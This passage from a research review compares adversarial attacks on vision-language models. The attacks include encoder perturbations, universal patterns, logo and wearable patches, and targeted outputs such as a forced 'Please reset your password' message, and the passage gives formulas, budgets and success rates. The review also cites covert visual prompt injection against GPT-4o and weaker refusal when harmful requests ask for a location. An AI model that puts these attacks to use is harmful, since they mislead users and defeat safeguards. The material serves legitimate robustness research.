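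Question answering was the least affected of the four tasks, keeping on average 67% of its clean score under PRM. The researchers suggest that the models answer partly from language patterns and rely little on the image. A baseline given only the question, without the image, would test this. Such patterns seem likely in OK-VQA because many of its answers draw on general knowledge.

### From retrieval to grounding

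Several attacks come from work on retrieval, which matches images to captions or captions to images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) tests whether such attacks also damage grounding. Its method, HRA, produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

Each perturbation was trained on Flickr30K photographs and captions at ε = 12/255. HRA's loss pushes the encoder's representation of an altered image away from those of the original image and its caption, and does not involve bounding boxes. The table shows results for perturbations trained on ALBEF and tested first on Flickr30K retrieval, then on an ALBEF grounding model with the RefCOCO+ validation set.

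| Attack | Also changes the text? | Retrieval attack success (finding the caption) | Grounding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.2% |
| AdvCLIP | no | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| SGA | no | 74.9% | 47.6% |
| FD-UAP | no | 67.5% | 46.1% |
| ETU | no | 83.0% | 45.5% |
| C-PGC | yes | 84.4% | 39.2% |
| HRA | yes | 91.8% | 31.6% |

SGA here stands for stochastic gradient aggregation, not the older retrieval attack with the same initials. The four image-only attacks make most retrievals fail but lower grounding accuracy by only 3 to 6 points.

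HRA appears far stronger, but it replaces the most important word in each phrase. If "red cup" becomes "red" followed by an unrelated word, the phrase may no longer refer to the cup, so a model that selects something else hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Replacing a random word instead gave almost the same accuracy, 32.6%.

A retrieval test in the same paper separates the effects of image and text, which the grounding test doesn't. The perturbations were trained on CLIP and tested on ALBEF, which had to find an image for a caption. Changing only the image succeeded 21% of the time, changing only the text 58%, and changing both 70%. The word replacement may well account for much of the fall in grounding accuracy too.

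Captioning has no phrase to alter. HRA's perturbation, again trained on ALBEF, lowered the CIDEr score of the captioning model BLIP by 18%, from 131.4 to 108.2. This comparison changes the model, the task and the set of photographs at once. The grounding comparison also uses new photographs, but it keeps ALBEF as the model, in a version adapted for grounding.

The choice of training data could explain part of the weak transfer. Zhang and colleagues also trained perturbations on RefCOCO+ and tested them on Flickr30K retrieval. SGA's success rate on ALBEF was only 8.1% with RefCOCO+ training, compared with 74.9% with Flickr30K training. A perturbation trained on phrases for single objects may transfer poorly to whole captions, and vice versa.

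The small effect on grounding doesn't mean that ALBEF's grounding is hard to attack. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, an attack on ALBEF's match score lowered its grounding performance by 22 points on the same validation set with a sixth of the pixel budget, but that attack computed a new perturbation for each image.

### Reusing classification attacks

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a specific wrong output. *XSPA*, an attack by Hu and colleagues, changes only about 1% of an image's pixels, along two crossing lines. It can change each of those pixels by up to a quarter of the full range, so it isn't comparable with an attack at ε = 8/255. XSPA also doesn't purely test whether a classification attack works on other tasks. Its loss mainly makes CLIP assign the wrong class, but also moves the image towards text written as wrong captions and answers.

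As judged by GPT-4, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 78.6 to 46.4 out of 100 on adversarial images, and its share of correct answers fell from 68.0% to 47.5%. But a stricter test measured whether the same 214 images produced the chosen target in classification, question answering and captioning. CLIP chose the target class for 177 of the images, LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one target answer for 9, and BLIP-2 never mentioned the target object in a caption.

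Strengthening the classification attack didn't improve transfer to the other tasks. When the researchers let the attack choose the most influential pixels instead of restricting it to the X shape, classification success rose to 203 images, but the counts for the other two tasks were 8 and 0. Classification, captioning and question answering each used a different model, so the test can't separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of changing the model. Hu and colleagues conclude only that the results don't support a claim of shared targeted failure.

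Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, had more success with a visible change. Their attack, LoSA, keeps the outline of a familiar logo and optimizes its colours, size and position until CLIP assigns a chosen class to both a visible-light photograph and an infrared image of the same scene. The attacker needs only CLIP's scores for each class. The researchers added the logos digitally and did not test them on people wearing them.

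They then tested the same images, unchanged, on six vision-language models. On visible-light images, the target object appeared as part of the scene in 29.9% of captions and 23.4% of answers to questions about which object was present. On infrared images, the rates were 41.1% and 47.3%. These models generally describe infrared images less accurately to begin with. The weaker evidence for the real objects may give the logo more influence, but that is only a guess.

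Either of two differences could explain why LoSA's target appeared in captions and XSPA's didn't. Four of the six models use the same CLIP encoder that LoSA attacked, while XSPA's joint test used captions from BLIP-2, whose encoder differs from the one used in the attack. LoSA's logo also gives the model a visible shape to describe, whereas XSPA's thin lines of altered pixels may have no meaning outside the classifier.

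A visible patch can also lower scores by covering part of the image. Averaged over the six models, LoSA lowered caption scores on visible-light images by 11.3 points, while a random patch lowered them by 6.7. On BLIP-2 with CLIP's encoder, the two drops were almost equal, at 5.0 and 4.6 points. The drop in caption quality is therefore weaker evidence of semantic transfer than the appearance of the target object. The difference was larger on infrared images, where LoSA lowered scores by an average of 14.8 points and a random patch by 4.2.

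### Which parts of the image does each model use?

Even models with the same encoder may rely on different parts of an image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to LLaVA with the 20% that mattered most to CLIP's large encoder, the kind LLaVA uses. The average IoU between the two sets was 0.112. Two random sets of that size would be expected to share 4% of the image and together cover 36%, for an IoU of about 0.111. By this measure, the encoder's importance map predicted which patches LLaVA would use no better than chance.

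Grad-ECLIP's map, which depends on the text, did better, reaching an IoU of 0.223 with LLaVA. The method finds the patches most responsible for CLIP's match between an image and a caption. Hiding those patches also removed more of the important words from captions than hiding the same number at random. The overlap is still small, but the map gives an attacker without access to the model some idea of where to concentrate the perturbation.

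The attack in that paper, GDA, uses this map. ("Grounding" in its name refers to linking image regions to text, and the attack doesn't specifically target models that return boxes.) It writes a caption for the image, finds the relevant patches, and gives them more of the perturbation budget. If $M_{ij}$ is the relevance of a pixel in an image of $R$ by $R$ pixels, the pixel's budget is

$$\epsilon_{ij}=r\epsilon+(1-r)\,\epsilon R^2\,\frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_{u,v}M_{uv}}$$

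where $r$ is the share spread evenly over the image. This makes ε an average rather than a limit for every pixel. Suppose half of the budget is spread evenly and the relevant region covers a tenth of the image. By this formula, pixels in that region could change by up to 5.5ε. Unless the attack also caps individual pixels, comparing it with ordinary attacks at the same ε would favour GDA.

This approach also depends on the caption mentioning what the user will ask about. If the caption for the kitchen photograph leaves out the newspaper, GDA will use little of its budget there, and the model may still answer a question about the headline correctly. PRM covers the newspaper, but it spreads its budget over many patches that are irrelevant to any question.

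A shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer for clicks either, as the uneven results between OS-Atlas and UGround showed.

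## Does the same perturbation damage captions more than short answers?

Caption scores usually fall further than answer scores under the same attack, but part of the gap comes from how researchers score the two tasks. A caption that describes the wrong scene scores close to zero, while a model that can no longer recognize what is in the image can still guess many short answers correctly.

The main evidence comes from *VEAttack*, which attacks the vision encoder without using a question, caption or label. The attack doesn't depend on what the user later asks about the image, so results for different tasks are easier to compare than when each task has its own attack.

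### An attack without a task

The attacker runs the clean photograph through the encoder and stores the resulting patch tokens. Projected gradient descent then changes the photograph until its patch tokens point in a different direction:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(f_V(x+\delta),\,f_V(x)\big)$$

Here $f_V(x)$ stands for the patch tokens of image $x$. PRM, the earlier attack on CLIP, applies a similar loss at every layer and includes the class token. *VEAttack* applies its loss only to the encoder's output and leaves out the class token, because models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to the language model. An attack on the class token can change the patch tokens only indirectly, through the pixels.

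The paper estimates how much strength the indirect route loses. If the class token pays equal attention to all $n_v$ patches, it takes only about $1/(n_v+1)$ of its content from each one. A push on the class token therefore spreads thinly over the patches on the way back to the pixels. On the way forward, each patch token again picks up only a small part of the change. Added up over all patches, the change is at most

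$$\frac{\|\Delta z_v\|_F}{\|\Delta z_{cls}\|_2}\;\le\;\frac{s^2+2s}{\sqrt{n_v}}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{\sqrt{n_v}}$$

where $\Delta z_v$ and $\Delta z_{cls}$ are the changes in the patch tokens and the class token, and $s$ is short for $\sigma_V(1+\delta_A)$. $\delta_A$ measures how far attention departs from uniform, and $\sigma_V$ is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a token. With 256 patches, 3/√256 is 0.19, so the patch tokens together change less than a fifth as much as the class token.

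The bound rests on strong assumptions: a single attention layer with nearly uniform attention, $\sigma_V$ close to 1, and earlier layers that pass the change on at the same size. The paper measures $\sigma_V$ as 1.23 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which raises the 3 to about 4 and the bound to 0.25. Nearly uniform attention is harder to accept, since attention is meant to favour some patches over others.

A second result concerns the projection layer between the encoder and the language model. If this layer is a single matrix whose smallest singular value is $\sigma_{\min}$, a change of size Δ in the patch tokens changes the vectors that the language model receives by at least $\sigma_{\min}\Delta$. The paper gives $\sigma_{\min}$ as 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that model's projection has two layers, so the result doesn't strictly apply to it. A changed vector also doesn't guarantee a wrong word.

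The experiments support the choice of patch tokens better than the theory does. These are the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 4/255:

| Tokens attacked | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

F1 combines two shares: how many of the model's "yes" replies are right, and how many of the objects present it confirms.

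The patch-token attack isn't stronger on every model. On MiniGPT-4 at ε = 8/255, it lowered CIDEr only to 10.0, while a class-token attack from the AttackVLM family lowered it to 5.4. The paper nevertheless describes its patch-token attack as consistently stronger.

The best loss also depends on the task. When the researchers replaced cosine similarity with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, the attack damaged captions much less (34.3) but VQAv2 answers more (33.2).

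### How far each score falls

The researchers attacked LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B parameters) and OpenFlamingo-9B, an open model that also uses a CLIP encoder. The table gives averages across the three models at ε = 4/255 after 100 steps.

| Test | Clean | Attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
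| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE (F1) | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

The clean scores come from whole datasets and the attacked ones from 500 random images, but differences this large can't come from sampling.

One row of the original comparison contains a misprint. The POPE averages listed for the class-token attack, 49.3 and 45.0, are the same as its VQAv2 averages, but its three per-model POPE scores at ε = 4/255 average 55.8. The misprint makes this older attack look stronger than the new one on POPE, when it is weaker according to the per-model scores.

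The large fall for captions depends partly on the choice of CIDEr. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper also scored the same attack with four other caption measures:

| Caption measure | Clean | Attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 115.5 | 7.1 | 94% |
| SPICE | 22.4 | 2.9 | 87% |
| BLEU-4 | 33.0 | 4.4 | 87% |
| METEOR | 28.3 | 10.9 | 61% |
| ROUGE-L | 56.6 | 30.7 | 46% |

Measured by ROUGE-L, captions lost slightly less than VQAv2 answers did on the same model (48%), but ROUGE-L understates the damage. It counts words that appear in the same order in the two captions being compared, and "a man on a" appears in captions of very different photographs, so even a bad caption has a high minimum score, much as a bad answer does on a yes/no test. SPICE, which compares objects and relations, fell by 87%, and the paper's sample captions mention a bear or a game controller that isn't in the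 photograph.

The gap also depends on the attack. VT-Attack, the method from *Break the Visual Perception*, targets the encoder like the first attack, but it ran for 1,000 steps. At the same budget, it lowered COCO caption scores by 82.8% and VQAv2 scores by 59.9% in relative terms. That is a gap of 23 percentage points, compared with 49 for the first attack.

### Does attention explain the gap?

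*VEAttack* attributes the gap to attention, the weights the language model gives earlier tokens as it writes. Image tokens received an average weight of 0.10 in captioning and 0.08 in VQAv2, while tokens in the user's instruction received 0.35 and 0.47. If the model relies less on the image when answering questions, damage to the image should affect its answers less than its captions.

A difference of 0.02 is a weak explanation for such a large gap. The weight on the instruction also depends on its length in tokens, and questions and caption requests differ in length.

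In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5 and found that over 90% went to text tokens, mostly special tokens that carry little information. The pattern looked similar when they replaced the photograph with noise or removed it. If attention hardly changes without the picture, it is a poor measure of how much an answer depends on the picture. They also found that the image's share of attention shrank as a reply grew longer. On that evidence, the later words of a caption should be less sensitive to the image than a one-word answer.

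The TextVQA result also fits poorly with the attention explanation. TextVQA is a question-answering test, yet its scores fell by 75.7%, much closer to the drop for captions than to the drop for VQAv2. The paper gives no attention weights for TextVQA, so the explanation could still hold if they resemble those for captioning. A simpler explanation seems to be that a model can often guess whether a photograph contains a cup but can rarely guess what is written on a sign.

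### How much can the model guess?

Zhang and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about the colour, shape and number of 80 kinds of object without showing it a meaningful image. The model still answered, favouring "white", "round" and "many". Some of these guesses will be right, so the blind-baseline correction counts only what the image added to the score.

The correction changes almost nothing for captions. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, shuffled 1,000 human COCO captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and the average CIDEr was 3.0. A model without an image might score a little higher with a stock sentence, but the floor is clearly low. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 119.2 to 6.5 under the encoder attack, so with a floor of 3.0 it lost 97% of the score it gained from seeing the image.

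On VQAv2, the same model's score fell from 75.6 to 37.6. *VEAttack* does not include a run without images, so the table applies the correction to several possible blind scores.

| Blind score on VQAv2 | Share of visual benefit lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 30 | 83% |
| 36.4 | 97% |
| 44.6 | 123% |

The gap between captions and answers disappears if the model can score 36.4 without the image, which seems achievable. In the original VQA data, 38% of questions had a yes/no answer. If VQAv2 is similar, random guessing on those questions would contribute about 19 points. The model would then have to guess 28% of the other answers correctly, and these include many colours and small numbers.

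The last row uses a stand-in for a blind score. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B's encoder so strongly that the encoder matched only 0.15% of images with the right object label. LLaVA still scored 44.6 on VQAv2.

That figure is only a rough guide. Another of their attacks lowered the encoder's accuracy even further, to 0.04%, yet LLaVA still scored 75.2. An encoder can apparently fail to name the main object and still pass on much useful information, so some of the 44.6 may come from the image. A blind score from a different model would also be only approximate, because models differ in how well they guess and how they phrase their guesses. Settling this would require running LLaVA on the same questions without the images.

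TextVQA answers are harder to guess. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 39.0 to 8.6, a loss of 78% if the blind score is zero. If the blind score were about 8, the loss would match the caption figure.

The correction doesn't work for POPE because F1 has no single floor. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "yes" is right half the time but has an F1 of 66.7. *CoLLaVO* (2024) reports that MM-GPT had an accuracy of 50.0% on POPE's adversarial subset, confirmed every object that was present, and scored 66.7. A model that says "yes" at random half the time has an F1 of 50. LLaVA-1.5-13B's fall from 84.1 to 44.7 is therefore 226% of its visual benefit if the floor is 66.7 and 116% if it is 50. A model that ignored the image and said "yes" to about 40% of the questions would also score 44.7, so the attack may have made LLaVA answer at random, with "no" slightly more often than "yes".

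OpenFlamingo's F1 on POPE was 65.7 before any attack, lower than it would have scored by always answering "yes". Attacks therefore had little room to reduce its score, and including OpenFlamingo in the average makes POPE look more robust.

POPE scores can also change substantially without an attack. Zhang and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 from 76 to about 84 by making its word choice less random. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compares ways to read "yes" or "no" from a model's output. On the adversarial subset, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 0.852 when the program read the generated text. When the program used token IDs from a different language model's vocabulary, the model scored 0.667 or 0, depending on how many tokens the program counted.

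Accuracy on yes/no questions has a clearer floor, at 50% on a balanced set. Cui and colleagues report that the strongest version of one attack cut InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE from 82.8% to 52.0%. That is a relative fall of 37%, but the model lost 94% of its accuracy above the floor, which is what seeing the image had added. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 58%. So the floor accounts for most of the apparent robustness of yes/no answers on InstructBLIP and less of it on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

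### Attacks that use the right answer

A model's ability to guess doesn't protect it when the attacker knows the question, because an attack that lowers the probability of the right answer also lowers the chance of a correct guess.

Schlarmann and Hein showed this as early as 2023. They had full access to OpenFlamingo-9B and ran a 500-step attack to make one reference caption or answer less likely. The table shows results for 1,000 examples from each dataset, with no demonstration images in the prompt.

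| Test | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA (accuracy) | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| VizWiz (accuracy) | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

At the smaller perturbation budget, short answers on OK-VQA lost 94% of their score, compared with 89% for COCO captions. VizWiz answers lost 83%. One reason for the smaller drop may be that people often marked VizWiz questions "unanswerable", and a model under attack may earn credit for giving the same reply. At the same budget, a plane taking off was captioned "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl". At the larger budget, COCO captions scored lower than shuffled human captions.

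Making a caption wrong took far fewer attack steps than forcing specific wording. In a test on 100 images at ε = 1/255, ten steps cut CIDEr to 38.6, but the targeted attack never succeeded. After 5,000 steps, CIDEr was 7.5 and the targeted attack succeeded on 83% of images. Longer targets were also harder to force. With 500 steps at the same ε, OpenFlamingo produced "Please reset your password" for 52% of images and a longer false claim about vaccination for 4%. At ε = 4/255, the rates were 100% and 84%.

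*VEAttack* repeats the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B and adds a transfer test. The researchers used APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, to attack one task at a time, and measured the effect on all three tasks. Each row of the table shows which task the attack targeted.

| Attack built for | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
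| COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| No task (encoder only) | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

An attack aimed directly at VQAv2 answers lowered accuracy to 25.3, compared with 38.4 under the encoder attack. Much of the robustness of answers in the main experiment therefore reflects the use of an attack that doesn't use the question. Even so, direct attacks cut caption scores by 89%, compared with 66% for VQAv2 and 75% for OK-VQA, so some gap remains before any correction for guessing. A stronger white-box attack that combines several methods reduced the same model's TextVQA accuracy to 0.0.

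Attacks built for captions also transferred to each question set better than attacks built for the other question set. This may be because a caption usually names the main objects in a photograph and some of their surroundings, so an attack on it has to disturb more of the scene than an attack on a single answer. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it fits one of the failed attacks it reports, in which the encoder attack left LLaVA's answer about the brand of a monitor correct.

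### What the question gives away

Cui and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 with a different kind of encoder attack, which pushes an image away from a particular text, either a caption or a label such as "a photo of a sheep". They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. For captions, they checked whether the human caption most similar to the model's, out of all those in the test, was one written for the same image. The table shows relative falls after 20 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255.

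| Test | LLaVA-1.5-13B | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | 64% | 96% | 95% |
| VQAv2 | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| TextVQA | 17% | 15% | 23% |
| POPE | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| ScienceQA | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The caption test is strict, because a caption that becomes slightly vaguer may match some other photograph better. The rows also differ in their images and in the attack's target, which was the main object's label for VQAv2 and the average of five human captions for captioning.

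Cui and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. The first is that many questions are not about the attacked object. In one example, LLaVA misdescribed an attacked photograph of a plane and got the plane's colour wrong, but still answered correctly whether the picture was taken at sunset. Across VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions such as "What animal" and "What color", and least on questions that begin with "Is", "Has" or "Can". Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack does less damage to answers about side details. But questions that begin with "Is" or "Can" mostly have yes/no answers, so guessing would produce the same pattern. Comparing yes/no questions about the attacked object with yes/no questions about the background would separate the two explanations.

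Their second reason is that a question's text can contain useful information. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the text is often enough to find the answer. LLaVA could also answer "Resting" to "Why is the cow laying down?" without the picture.

Cui and colleagues asked each model to name the main object in a photograph, then asked again with a one-sentence description of the correct object in the prompt. Under the same attack, the description raised LLaVA's accuracy from 48% to 74% and BLIP-2's from 29% to 88%. Under a much stronger attack, at ε = 0.2, BLIP-2 reached 98%, slightly more than on clean images. They recognize that BLIP-2 was probably ignoring the image and taking the answer from the description. The experiment therefore shows that a hint can replace the image, but it doesn't show that a hint helps the model see the image better.

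They then removed the hint's advantage by asking a separate yes/no question about each of 20 candidate objects, each with its own description, and choosing the object with the most confident "yes". LLaVA's accuracy under attack was 65%, compared with 48% for the open question. Some of that gain must come from the shorter list, since the open question appears to have been scored against all of COCO's object classes.

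Example images in the prompt gave far less protection than a written hint. When Schlarmann and Hein gave OpenFlamingo four clean examples with captions before the attacked photograph, its CIDEr score at ε = 1/255 was 11.3, compared with 9.6 without them.

### Newer models

Encoder-only attacks still make more recent models misdescribe images. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their loss is the squared distance between the encoder's original and altered vectors, and the encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. After 50 steps at ε = 0.05, about 13/255, a language model classified between 93.0% and 99.8% of the one-sentence descriptions as no longer matching those of the clean images. When the attack aimed to produce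 the description of another, randomly chosen photograph, its success rate ranged from 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision.

A control with random noise of the same size would help show how many of the mismatches were only changes in wording. Zini and colleagues asked for descriptions but not short answers, so their results can't show whether the gap between the two persists.

The MABA experiment covers both tasks on newer models, but it isn't a neutral comparison because it steers images away from a reference caption. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, caption scores fell by 67% and VQAv2 accuracy by 35%. If caption scores would be zero without the image and Qwen could answer 38% of the questions without it, then both tasks lost the same share of the score that depends on the image. The same calculation gives 37% to 44% for LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 48% for Claude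 4.5.

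## Is grounding more vulnerable than question answering or object detection?

Few studies attack grounding and question answering on the same model, which would be the simplest way to compare them. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) did so for two models, and on one of them grounding failed almost twice as often as question answering. The best evidence for the comparison with object detection is a 2026 experiment with patches placed on people, in which vision-language models and detectors failed at overlapping rates but often in different ways.

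### One attack on answers, boxes and captions

Yin and colleagues classify question answering as a closed-set problem and grounding as an open-ended one. In Unitab and OFA, the two models they tested on both tasks, the same decoder generates the answer or the box token by token, so the outputs differ less than those labels suggest. For a box, Unitab generates four tokens from a separate vocabulary of locations.

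The attacker has a model's public weights but not those of the versions fine-tuned for each task, though they can query a fine-tuned version to see whether its output has changed. The image attack works much like PRM, turning the encoder's vectors away from their original directions at every layer. It does the same to the image's vectors in the network that combines the image with the question or phrase. It doesn't use the correct answer or box. If the altered image alone doesn't change the output, the full attack also replaces one word of the text.

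The table gives the percentage of initially correct outputs that the attack made wrong, from 5,000 examples per dataset. A box counts as wrong if its IoU with the correct box is 0.5 or less.

| Model | Test | ε | Image altered | Image and text altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitab | VQAv2 | 16/255 | 48.4 | 62.2 |
| Unitab | RefCOCO | 4/255 | 89.7 | 93.5 |
| Unitab | RefCOCO+ | 4/255 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
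| Unitab | RefCOCOg | 4/255 | 91.3 | 95.6 |
| OFA | VQAv2 | 16/255 | 54.1 | 78.8 |
| OFA | RefCOCO | 4/255 | 40.8 | 56.6 |
| OFA | RefCOCO+ | 4/255 | 46.4 | 58.1 |
| OFA | RefCOCOg | 4/255 | 54.6 | 73.3 |

The column for altered images gives the better comparison, because changing a word in the text can change what a phrase refers to. In one of the paper's examples, the attack replaces "small" with "cute", which could describe a different child. When only the image was altered, Unitab failed far more often at predicting boxes than at answering questions, but OFA did not.

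However, the attack's pixel budget was only 4/255 for grounding, compared with 16/255 for question answering. Yin and colleagues lowered it because changing a single coordinate can spoil a box, and because a smaller budget made the differences between attack methods clearer. With 16/255 for both tasks, more boxes would presumably have failed, and OFA's boxes might have failed more often than its answers too.

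The rule for scoring answers also inflates the attack success rates for question answering. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the most highly scored human answer, so a change from "red" to "maroon" would count as a successful attack. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 650 answers from a third model, ViLT, after the full attack. The workers called 287 (44%) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct, whereas the automatic success rate on ViLT was 78%. For an older attack that alters only the image, the workers called 28% of answers definitely wrong, and the automatic rate was 50%. If the 54.1% rate on OFA is too high by a similar factor, the real rate is about 30%, which is below all three of OFA's grounding rates.

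Nobody ran a similar check on boxes, which can also be nearly right. Yin and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes stretched or deformed the original box, and some of the resulting boxes may still have covered most of the object.

Guessing has the opposite effect and makes answers look more robust, as it did with VEAttack. If Unitab could answer 47% of these questions without the image but place no boxes correctly without it, the attack removed the same share of the image's contribution from both tasks. That 47% is a little higher than the estimates for VQAv2 as a whole, but the model had already answered these questions correctly, so they are probably easier to guess. Guessing could therefore explain Unitab's whole gap in the table, but it doesn't account for the smaller budget used in the attack on boxes.

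The contrast between the two models is harder to explain. It also appears with the older attack that the crowd workers also judged, which broke 65% of Unitab's boxes on RefCOCO and 34% of its answers, compared with 16% of OFA's boxes and 34% of its answers. The paper mentions that Unitab's original training concentrated on matching words to boxes, while OFA's covered a wider mix of tasks. The public Unitab model may therefore be closer to its fine-tuned grounding version, which would help an attack made on one work on the other, though the paper doesn't test this.

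OFA's captions degraded more than its answers at the same budget. The image attack cut their CIDEr score from 145.4 to 2.2, a fall of over 98%. The lowest success rate on any OFA task in the main comparison was on visual entailment, where altering the image broke 29% of correct outputs. In this task, the model only has to choose a label for whether a sentence follows from the picture. The task isn't robust in general, though, since ALBEF's accuracy on it collapsed when the attack targeted the label.

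On balance, these results suggest that grounding was the easier target, at least on Unitab. Both models are small by current standards. Even for these two models, the experiment would need equal budgets and a blind baseline to settle the question.

### Later benchmarks leave out question answering

In *One Object, Multiple Lies*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in budgets by using the same altered image for four tasks: captioning, object detection, naming the object in a given box, and finding an object from its category. They attacked OFA, Florence-2 and UnifiedIO-2 at ε = 16/255. None of these tasks is question answering, although naming the object in a box is similar.

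The attacker tries to make every task treat one object as another, for example a cat as a dog. The rules for success are not equally strict:

| Task | The attack succeeds if the model |
|---|---|
| Captioning | mentions a dog and doesn't mention a cat |
| Object detection | reports a dog in roughly the cat's position |
| Naming the object in a box | says "dog" for the cat's box |
| Finding an object | is asked for a dog and draws a box around the cat |

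The rule for finding an object is the most doubtful, because the photographs never contain the target category. A model that returns a box for every request might choose the cat even in the original photograph, since the cat is the most similar object in it. The success rate for this task therefore means little without the rate on unaltered images.

The benchmark's main score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds on all four tasks. If an attack succeeded 80% of the time on each task and the successes were independent, only 41% of images would count. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same tasks and models in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They found that an attack optimized for one task does well on that task but succeeds on all four much less often than their own method. Both papers are more useful for studying transfer between tasks than for ranking the tasks by vulnerability.

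Other recent papers test grounding and text output on different models. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) tests grounding on ALBEF and captioning on BLIP. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) uses ALBEF to make images for its grounding test and reports separate success rates for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and six other large models.

Commercial models are clearly vulnerable when they write text. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its attack on GPT-4o's captions succeeded 81% of the time under a lenient criterion and 74% under a strict one. The paper also tests an attack on question answering that tries to make the model reply "None of above." No published test seems to measure how slightly altered images affect the boxes that commercial models return. The closest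 is the experiment in which visible decoy icons misled Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The same request in two forms

Another weakness of comparing datasets is that they differ in content as well as in the form of the output. A VQAv2 question may be about the weather in a photograph, while a RefCOCO phrase refers to a particular person. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by writing each request twice, once for a text answer and once for a point or a box, with the same image and intent.

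Their study concerns harmful requests, which a model should refuse. It contains 15,401 matched pairs and covers five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In all three categories of harm, every model refused less often when the request asked for a location. The average gap ranged from 31 to 59 percentage points by category, and safety instructions in the system prompt did not close it.

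These results come from unaltered photographs, so they don't measure resistance to altered images. A model can interpret a picture correctly and still comply with a harmful request. The cause also seems to be safety training rather than vision. When Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on refusals to questions only, it refused more harmful questions in two of the three categories but refused even fewer requests for locations than before.

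The scoring rule probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. It counts an empty reply or a box around something plainly irrelevant as a refusal, so a failed attempt to locate the object may be scored as a refusal.

A study of adversarial images could use the same design. For the photograph of the kitchen table, researchers could ask the model "What is next to the plate?" and tell it to "Draw a box around the object next to the plate", then repeat both requests with the same altered image. They would keep only the pairs that the model got right before the attack, and would repeat the requests without the image to measure guessing. Any remaining difference would come from the form of the output and the rule for scoring it, rather than from different objects or questions.

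### Patches on people

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compares five vision-language models with six object detectors, which are networks built specifically to return boxes. Three of the detectors recognize a fixed set of categories, and the other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which match image regions to a typed word. The vision-language models have at most 4 billion parameters, a size suited to robots and other devices with limited computing power.

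For each model, the researchers optimized a square patch to prevent the model from locating the person wearing it. They had full access to the model and trained the patch on 1,324 photographs, each showing one person. Unlike a perturbation computed for one image, the same patch has to work in every photograph. It sits at the centre of the person, and its sides are half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so the head and limbs usually stay visible. The researchers tested the patch on 331 other photographs.

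A patch could cause a failure simply by covering part of the person. To control for this, Liang and colleagues first cover the same area with a plain gray square. They then count only the photographs in which the model still finds the person, and call the result the conditional attack success rate:

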